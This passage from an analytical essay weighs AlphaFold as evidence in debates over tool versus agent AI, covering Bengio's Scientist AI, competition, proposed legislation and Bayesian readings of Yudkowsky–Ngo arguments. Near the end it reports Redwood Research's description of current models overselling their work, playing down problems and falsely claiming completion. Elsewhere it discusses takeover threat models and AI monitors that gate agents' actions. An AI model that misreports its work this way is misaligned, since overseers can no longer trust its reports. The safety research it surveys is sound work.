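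Some people expect AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can substitute for workers in many jobs, because medical progress depends on industries as well as discoveries. Extra money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed things that didn't exist yet, such as plants that liquefy helium on a large scale. On this view, better medical AI would not be enough to cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease, because somebody also has to develop, make and deliver the treatments.

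This is a good objection to expecting too much from one tool, but it is less clear how far it favours agents. An agent that can work as an engineer, a trial administrator or a factory planner could shorten many steps that AlphaFold can't, but volunteers would still have to take a drug for months before anyone knew whether it worked. Agents should also be compared with a range of tools used by skilled people, since that is what Aguirre proposes. Nobody has measured what such a range could achieve, and AlphaFold's figures give little idea of it.

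Doing without general systems would probably mean giving up more today than in March 2025, when Aguirre could point to narrow systems as some of the most capable in existence. In 2026 general-purpose models proved famous conjectures and ran a physics experiment, so excluding them would mean losing some proven scientific ability. A policy need not exclude all of them, because a model that proves theorems on request could still count as a tool under Aguirre's definition.

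### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants AI that has broad knowledge but no agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world from observations without acting in it. It is meant to explain almost anything, including human behavior, whereas AlphaFold, which also has no goals, deals only with molecules.

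Scientist AI has two parts. One is a world model, which generates theories to explain the data. The other answers questions using those theories, and attaches a probability to each answer. Both parts keep track of how uncertain they are. In the ideal version, the system doesn't pick its favourite theory and answer as if it were true. It averages over all the theories, giving each a weight equal to its probability in light of the data:

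P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory, data)

For example, suppose that one theory about a new drug has a probability of 70% and implies a 10% chance of liver damage. A rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies an 80% chance. The system should report a risk of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8, which is 31%. If it had relied on the more likely theory alone, it would have reported 10%, and a doctor might have gone ahead with the drug. An exact calculation over every possible theory would take too much computation, so Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to approximate it.

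The same probabilities could protect people from other AIs. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the proposed action causes serious harm, and the agent could go ahead only if that chance was below a limit people had set. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to help human scientists, and eventually to help build smarter AI safely. They argue that it could design experiments by predicting which test would be most informative, so science wouldn't need agents trained to pursue goals.

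To stop the system from developing goals, they would train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the real world. AlphaFold was trained this way too, and it is a fair example of how well such training can work on one problem.

AlphaFold's lack of knowledge about people is a further protection, which Scientist AI would not have. Bengio and colleagues treat narrowing an AI's knowledge as a separate way to reduce risk, which works by making the system less capable. They don't apply it to Scientist AI, which needs enough knowledge of people to predict the harm an agent's plan might do. If hidden goals did arise in Scientist AI, it would have the knowledge to pursue them. AlphaFold's safety is therefore weak support for the proposal, which has to rest on its own methods for keeping goals out.

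The problem Yudkowsky raised with Ngo about an AI that only writes plans down also applies to Scientist AI. Somebody could ask it how likely each of a thousand possible actions is to make a certain company the richest in the world, then have a simple program carry out the action with the highest probability. The combination would be an agent, even if Scientist AI had no goals. Bengio and colleagues' safeguards address how the system itself might acquire goals. They can't by themselves prevent a careless owner from building such an agent, so the proposal still needs rules about who may use the system and how.

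### Why competition favours agents

The best-known argument that tools will lose to agents comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. It begins with speed and cost. A person has to read a tool's answer, decide what to do and do it, whereas an agent can act immediately, a million times a day, without anyone approving each step. In a business where delays cost money, the firm that removes the person will tend to win, provided the agent is reliable enough.

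Branwen's more original claim is that agents will also be better at thinking, because thinking well involves making choices. A system can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a hard problem, which outside program to consult and which experiment to run to settle a doubtful point. A system that learns to make these choices well will get more from the same data and computing power than one that follows a fixed procedure. So even a developer who wants only better answers from an AI has a reason to make it more like an agent.

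Competition pushes companies to build agents, because if one refuses, its rivals can offer a better product. Even if every company would prefer that they all build only tools, each gains by building agents instead. The abilities that make agents attractive, such as gathering information, getting around obstacles and acting without supervision, also make them dangerous, so a company can't easily remove the danger and keep the advantage.

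AlphaFold is a partial exception to the claim about thinking. It succeeded with an almost fixed procedure because DeepMind's researchers had already made most of the important choices, and those choices suited nearly all proteins. An agent might have done better on the others. For example, when AlphaFold has too few related sequences to work from, an agent could search other databases or ask a laboratory for a measurement. The expert-assisted entry that beat AlphaFold 3 on RNA also suggests that even structure prediction left some room for judgement.

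Branwen's argument also doesn't imply that tools will disappear. An agent that needs a protein structure has no reason to work it out from scratch when AlphaFold can predict it in a minute. Agents have already begun to use AlphaFold in protein design, as human scientists do. Competition will probably spread narrow tools and make agents some of their main users, which isn't the future that Tegmark and Aguirre are asking for.

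The companies' statements and actions fit this prediction. A few weeks after the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) wrote that DeepMind was founded to build AGI responsibly and described AI as possibly the ultimate tool for scientific discovery, so they evidently didn't regard AlphaFold as a reason to stop pursuing AGI. Aguirre notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also founded to develop AGI, and he thinks companies are drawn by the prospect of a large share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. A company gets that share by replacing workers, and AlphaFold replaces very few. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe the leading companies as increasingly focused on general agents.

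The argument is weaker as a claim that nothing can be done. Companies compete within laws, and societies have sometimes given up useful technologies because they were dangerous. Aguirre's example is human bioengineering. He also thinks limits on computation would change which designs are profitable. If no one could train an enormous general model, companies would put their money into better, more specialised smaller systems, and the safer design would become the practical one. In 2026 he was still arguing for purpose-built tools under human control, backed by liability and international cooperation, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*.

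### How the law might treat narrow systems

A law that steers developers towards tools has to distinguish tools from agents. Aguirre would do this mainly through liability. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would have to pay for any harm the systems cause, even without proof of carelessness. Every company that helped make the system would share the responsibility. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that people can reliably control it. AlphaFold would easily qualify for the exemption because it is narrow and passive.

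He doesn't think narrowness should always be enough. An expert AI for virology, he writes, should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive, because a person could use it to make a dangerous virus. This is an important limit on AlphaFold as a model for policy, since its good record partly reflects the kind of question it answers.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is the bill closest to what Tegmark and Aguirre want. It has not become law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exemption for narrow scientific systems, but the ban would not cover AlphaFold. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that could plan and carry out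 the disempowerment of humanity. AlphaFold meets neither definition, because it exceeds human performance at one task and can't plan anything.

The bill they introduced three weeks later seems to set a higher bar. It covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, and the official summary of that part sets the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. Aguirre's figures put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and AlphaFold at about 2 × 10²⁰, which is 50,000 times below the threshold.

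Aguirre's figure for AlphaFold may be too low. AlphaFold 2 was trained for eleven days on 128 processor cores, each capable of around 60 trillion operations a second, which comes to about 7 × 10²¹ operations if the cores were never idle. Even that total is more than a thousand times below the pause's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But because the threshold measures only the amount of computation, the pause would cover a future protein model that needed 10²⁵ operations, however narrow and harmless it was.

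The bill also bans what it calls precursors to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that these are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and it would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason objects that the sponsors say today's leading models have this ability, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies are already developing.

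AlphaFold does nothing for AI research, but some other narrow tools might speed it up. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster ways to multiply certain matrices, and training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. Its improvements were probably too small to count as greatly accelerating AI research, but a much better successor might count, even though it would only do algebra. Perhaps the bill's sponsors would want to ban such a tool, because they worry about faster AI research. In that case the bill would restrict some narrow tools on purpose, and scientists who build narrow tools could not assume they were exempt.

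The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI that developers build and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because the exemption depends on purpose, it clearly fits a system like AlphaFold when researchers use it only for research. It could also cover a general agent built only for research, so it gives developers no particular reason to prefer narrow tools.

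Opponents of the American bill point to the benefits that more capable AI could bring. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. Aguirre would reply that tools can provide most of these benefits. ITIF's objection is stronger if medical progress requires systems that choose experiments and manage projects than if most of the gains come from giving human researchers better predictions.

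In September, Cappelletti (2026) judged in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Casar was calling for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Such a law would not affect AlphaFold. Depending on its wording, it might also let companies sell general agents for every other kind of work, in which case it would give them little reason to build narrow tools instead.

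## How much should one such success change a person's mind?

A success like AlphaFold's should change a person's mind only to the extent that the competing views implied different odds of it beforehand. If two people disagree about AI but both expected the result, it gives neither of them a reason to switch, however impressive it is. If one of them had thought it nearly impossible, that person should move a long way towards the other's view.

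### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem makes this exact. For a claim and one rival:

odds after the result = odds before it × P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the rival is true)

Suppose someone starts with even odds between two views. The strong claim is that every highly capable system must plan over outcomes, and the rival view is that many valuable tasks need no planning. The numbers in this example are invented. If the strong claim were true, this person would see only a 5% chance of a system predicting protein structures well without planning. The chance isn't zero because predicting structures might not count as a high capability. If the rival view were true, they would put the chance at 80%. After AlphaFold, the odds of the strong claim to the rival view are 5 to 80, so their belief in the strong claim has fallen from 50% to about 6%.

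The success is much weaker evidence against the default claim. Someone who holds that claim expects planning only in systems that do hard enough tasks, and predicting protein structures may not be hard enough, so they could reasonably have given this result a 60% chance. The odds are then 60 to 80, and belief in the default claim falls only from 50% to about 43%.

The result depends heavily on that 60%: if an unbiased estimate were 30%, belief would fall to about 27%. People who already know a result tend to overstate how likely they would have thought it, and Yudkowsky had no old forecast to check himself against. In the later conversation about science, he and Ngo discussed whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. None came to mind, and Yudkowsky said he usually couldn't get such predictions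 from his model of the future. He did call GPT-3 some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it.

How much a person should change their mind also depends on which part of the result surprised them. Someone could have been very surprised that anyone predicted protein structures so well by 2020, but sure that the first system to do it would do no planning. That person should revise their view of how fast AI is moving, but has learned nothing about agency. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't foreseen the date, which is largely this kind of surprise.

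### The tasks that AI does first

Yudkowsky also thought that early successes are a biased sample of hard tasks. An old complaint in the field is that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it. Yudkowsky offered what he called a "very valid sibling" of this complaint, that the tasks AI manages sooner than expected will mostly be those that need shallower thought than expected. So when GPT-3 appeared, he took it partly as evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had thought, and partly as evidence that GPT-3's task was easier than he had thought.

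Yudkowsky gave Go and driving as examples. Many people were surprised when AlphaGo won because they thought Go needed much deeper thought than chess. Yudkowsky believed AlphaGo probably did think more deeply than Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, but not by as much as the writer Douglas Hofstadter had expected. Driving surprised people in the opposite direction. It had looked well suited to machine learning, but the last 0.1% of driving conditions turned out to be hard for shallow methods. A list of AI's triumphs in 2021 would have included Go but not driving, so anyone judging from it would have missed the second example.

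In another invented example, one person thinks that 10% of the famous hard problems in science will yield to shallow methods within some period, and another thinks that 60% will. Whoever is right, the first problem solved will almost certainly be a shallow one, so they learn almost nothing from finding out that it was shallow. To learn more, they need to choose the problems beforehand. Suppose they pick ten at random and wait until the period ends. If AI solves three, the result slightly favours the first person, by about 4 to 3. If it solves five, the result favours the second by about 135 to 1.

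A steady run of surprises should shift estimates of how many tasks are shallow, provided that people count the failures too. Nobody has kept a list of both. Failed attempts get less publicity than successes, and a problem that AI hasn't solved yet may be one it solves next year.

Protein folding is better evidence than most AI successes because people singled it out before anyone knew whether AI could do it. If Soares remembers correctly, doubters chose it as the least plausible step in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, so the optimists didn't pick it from a list of things AI had already done. Some selection remains, though, because people might have doubted other steps in the scenario too, and everybody now talks about folding because AI has done it.

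Yudkowsky accepted that more surprises would come. His one qualm was that people could now buy more shallow thinking than ever and were looking for surprising uses for it. But he thought it was harder to name the next surprise in advance. Someone who tried in 2014 would probably have said self-driving cars, when the right answer was Go. Ngo suggested that a simple rule would have worked, which is to pick the task most similar to one that AI has already done, since Go is like chess. Yudkowsky objected that the chess techniques had already failed at Go, while there had been sudden recent progress in driving. Ngo said Yudkowsky was free to call this hindsight, because Ngo hadn't been thinking much about AI at the time.

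Chess, Go and protein structure prediction all had a clear score that a computer could calculate. Ngo's rule suggests that someone who has seen AI succeed at all three should now expect more tasks with a clear score to need little depth, but should change their estimate much less for a task like running a drug project, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was good.

### Can the pessimists' view lose?

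The selection argument is an excuse only if Yudkowsky waits until AI has done a task to call it shallow. If he can do that with every task, no success will ever count against his view.

On at least one occasion, Yudkowsky said how he would interpret a success before it happened. Ngo asked him to suppose that a successor to GPT-3 could debate a professor of economics and hold a reasonable position. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be making points it had read somewhere or good new ones that no professor had ever made. Ngo chose the first, because he thought the second would be very hard to verify and a high bar even for professors. Yudkowsky then said that a system could do this without being able to do science. Language models can now argue about economics quite well. Yudkowsky can fairly say that this isn't evidence against his view, but he can't count it as a successful prediction either.

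Yudkowsky also said what would count against his view. In their conversation of 14 September 2021, he and Ngo were looking for the hardest thing people could safely get an AI to do. Yudkowsky thought they couldn't safely get one to build a system that makes two strawberries, identical at the level of cells but not molecules, and put them on a plate. He expected that the first AI able to do this would end the world. He thought the critical bar was something like inventing a whole engineering discipline in a domain where nobody can run lots of cheap, detailed simulations. Ngo called that "a pretty reasonable bar".

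The strawberry task is a real test of Yudkowsky's view, because he was wrong if an AI makes the strawberries and everyone is still alive. But the result would come very late, and if he was right, nobody would be alive to see it. People who have to decide now whether to build such systems need an earlier test.

One candidate came up when Ngo and Yudkowsky compared AI with people of low intelligence. Ngo argued that such people have the general intelligence that chimpanzees lack, and that their minds are built much like Einstein's. Because the gap is so small, he thought it would be odd if narrow AI could do better science than a village idiot but never catch up with Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that narrow AI's limits lay below the level of the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction, and they tried to design an experiment around it, replacing the village idiot with a person at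 the 10th percentile of intelligence.

Ngo proposed giving the person an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 the same questions. Yudkowsky said the comparison would be unfair because GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks. He thought the person should instead read a thousand online arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them. They never agreed on a test. AI agents now do research that almost nobody at the 10th percentile could do, but this refutes Yudkowsky only if the models behind them lack general intelligence in his sense, and he hadn't said how to tell whether a model has it.

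Yudkowsky said on 14 September that he expected AI to kill everyone "before self-driving cars are commercialized". Two months later he added a note calling this incautious, and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities, so the original prediction has failed. The new wording would have made it a much weaker claim, because almost no outcome could have contradicted it.

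Yudkowsky was more definite about the period before dangerous AI arrives. Soares suggested that Yudkowsky's model ruled out a long period with systems that were more than shallow but not yet frightening. Yudkowsky replied that his model allowed such a period, and that he would have no grounds for complaint if it happened. In November he decided that this had understated his confidence. He said he would be "very pleasantly surprised" if people spent five years with systems that could dramatically increase the world's economic output and were actually using them for that. No single principle ruled this out, he said, but several undramatic things would have to go differently from how he expected. His prediction could prove wrong while people still have time to act on the result, though they would first have to agree on when the five years began.

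Evidence can also count against the pessimists' view gradually, which is easier to miss. Suppose, using the invented figures for the default claim again, that five successes come in turn, each with a 60% chance if the claim is true and an 80% chance if its rival is. No single success changes belief in the claim much, but together they lower it from 50% to about 19%. That assumes each success is a separate piece of evidence. If all five happened because companies built bigger networks, they count for less than five separate pieces of evidence, and possibly for not much more than one.

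### Too much trust in one abstraction

More generally, Ngo distrusted Yudkowsky's estimates because Yudkowsky had already relied too heavily on one powerful idea, recursive self-improvement. Deep learning then produced powerful systems that didn't improve themselves, and Ngo thought Yudkowsky might be making the same mistake with consequentialism. They agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but Ngo doubted that anyone could infer much from this about the years before such an AI existed, when other things might matter more. AlphaFold is a fair example of his point, since someone who thought only about consequentialism would have had no reason to expect it.

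Yudkowsky said his old argument was correct but about the wrong subject, rather than too tidy for a messy world. He compared himself to a company that worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build it. The company's theory about a million users may have been right. He said his claims about self-improvement still hold for an AI smart enough to do it, but he had missed a more boring route to powerful AI, which was to run 10,000 specialised chips on a problem and get progress. He blamed this on the effort he had spent answering Hanson, whose audience was agreeing with him, which kept him from noticing that Hanson's case for slow progress could fail sooner and for a duller reason.

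Ngo answered that a forecast built on consequentialism needs the further premise that nothing else will make consequentialism less relevant. Without that premise, an argument can be correct about consequentialism and still fail as a forecast. Yudkowsky agreed, and said one learns to state such premises aloud. Ngo added that if somebody had told them in 2008 that a revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less sure that self-improvement was the thing to think about, even without knowing what the revolution would be. Yudkowsky thought his own warnings about unexpected miracles already covered this. He objected to expecting a particular surprise with particular benefits, which he compared to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball drawn was a 37.

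Ngo's point still holds despite this reply, because he didn't need to name the surprise. A forecaster who has missed one revolution should be less confident about the next. But being less confident in a pessimistic forecast doesn't mean being optimistic, because some surprises make things worse. Deep learning, for example, brought powerful AI sooner than many people had planned for.

They then argued about what would justify so much confidence. Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism is a looser version of expected utility theory, the mathematics of choosing between uncertain outcomes. Ngo asked what this theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky said it predicts, for example, that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. Ngo thought this was too easy because everyone already knew it. Yudkowsky thought that was unfair. He said evolutionary psychology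 predicts that people will enjoy sex, and that this still counts as a prediction even though it is common sense, because nothing else explains why people don't get the same pleasure from rolling down hills.

Ngo accepted that fitting existing data is some evidence for a theory. But he thought a theory deep enough to justify confident claims about things nobody can check yet should also yield new predictions that people can check. He said that cleverer people than either of them had badly overestimated how well an elegant theory fitted the facts they already had. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and people have already seen what both do. He said that when he is lost in a forest, he doesn't lament having no tested theory of forests. He tries to work out which way is north, then walks with less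 confidence than he would with a map. Ngo said he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so it was worth discussing the weaknesses of the theory that implied they were lost.

Later that day Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had held Christiano's essay on gradual takeoff to the same standard. He said much of the essay explains why the theories it discusses shouldn't have to fit even the past data on how quickly human ancestors progressed. He was right to ask for consistency, but this objection weakens Christiano's case without strengthening Yudkowsky's. If neither side has a record of surprising predictions, both should spread their probability over a wider range of outcomes than Yudkowsky did.

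### Plans for curing cancer and for winning at chess

In January 2022, Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* took up the argument about consequentialism by reconstructing a conversation between Raemon and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. He argues that most plans that work will involve gathering resources and steering towards a result, because that is a simple and effective way to do hard things. Most of those plans will do so in ways that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to be quite special to respect them. As in Soares's argument about laser-like plans, the danger comes from the plans themselves, regardless of who writes them.

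Ngo replied by asking readers to replace "cure cancer" throughout the argument with a series of other tasks: winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and so on up to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it plainly fails for chess. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to concede that it held for taking over the galaxy, but the argument doesn't explain why curing cancer should be grouped with that task rather than with chess.

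Some readers said that a powerful enough AI would be dangerous even at chess, since it might drug the grandmaster it was playing. Ngo agreed, but said this was beside the point. He wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do each task would be, and the fact that a highly agentic AI would misbehave at almost any task doesn't answer that. Another reader offered a better answer, that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo liked this, but asked why danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

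AlphaFold adds one more task to Ngo's list, though chess had already shown that the argument can't work for every task. AlphaFold helps show how useful a task can be and still be safe, since predicting protein structures is far more useful than playing chess. It is weaker evidence about how much contact with the world a safe task can involve, because predicting a structure is almost as isolated from the world as a game of chess.

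Ngo's list now has another result, because the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis also proves the original. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's Claude model and announced it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people had ever written in that language. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

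Williams asks in the subtitle whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". It may be a warning about capability, but it is weaker evidence about agency than it looks. The reader who tied danger to entanglement had also expected a safe system to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and Yudkowsky had already agreed that mathematics is shallower than science. Both sides expected such a result, so it should not change either side's mind much. It also doesn't fit neatly into Ngo's question about the first AI that can do a given task, because a mathematician steered the work and Claude can do many other things.

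### Do current systems say anything about dangerous ones?

A more radical position is that none of these results bears on the dangerous kind of AI. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that people have been misled by using the word "AI" for two different things. The older arguments about extinction concern systems that can model the world and scheme in it as humans do, but better. People who make the newer, more reassuring arguments are talking about whatever current training produces, and they mostly claim that language models contain no hidden schemer. Ruthenis accepts this, but concludes that language models are not the kind of system anyone was worried about. On this view, studying them to learn about the dangerous kind would be like studying gorillas' brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate with a human.

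On this view, a language model is safe because it is limited. Ruthenis thought companies could safely make such models a thousand times bigger, but that the models would never invent whole new fields of science by themselves. The risk was that somebody would find a small design change that removed the limit, and would still believe the new system was safe because the previous one had been.

This would apply even more strongly to AlphaFold, because it is less like a human schemer than any chatbot is. Optimists then couldn't cite AlphaFold to show that capable AI is safe, and pessimists couldn't cite its limits to show that safe AI is weak.

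Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI under control, thought Ruthenis had overstated the case. He argued that an AI no cleverer than a person could still transform research if it were cheap and ran a hundred times faster. Such an AI might do all its serious planning in written steps that people can read, because it can't do much in the single pass through the network that produces each word. Greenblatt put the chance of automating research with such AI at about 15%. Ruthenis allowed that such a system was conceivable, but expected it to need so much computing power that a new design would reach general intelligence first. Greenblatt also thought that careful experiments on current models could reveal much about later ones. He would have accepted the narrower claim that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots isn't much evidence about far more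 powerful systems. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be accurate and that current training does provide some data, such as how rewards shape a system, but mostly stood by the argument.

Another critic said that the older arguments had rested on predictions, such as a sudden takeoff and minds quite alien to ours, and that people could now check those predictions. Ruthenis replied that the important part of the argument didn't depend on them. That may be true of Ruthenis's own version, but the reply is convenient because it removes the parts that people can test.

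Ruthenis's two classes have become harder to keep apart since 2023, because companies now train language models to reason at length and to act through tools. Ruthenis could say that these are the design changes the essay warned about. If so, companies are gradually removing the limit in systems that people can study as it happens, which is closer to what the critics expected than to a single change that nobody notices.

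Even direct observation of these systems doesn't settle what they show, since people who use the same models every day can evidently form opposite opinions of them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) disputes a belief it attributes to many people, especially employees of AI companies, that current models genuinely try to do what they are supposed to. It describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't.

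One of Ruthenis's critics treated language models as evidence, with a likelihood ratio between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1, that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous consequentialism. That would move someone from even odds to between 60% and 67%. The critic thought people should make small updates like this all along, and larger ones as systems come to resemble the dangerous kind more closely, and asked those who hadn't begun when they planned to start. AlphaFold is weaker evidence on this question than language models are, because it had less of the work of science to do and had no knowledge of people that it could have misused.
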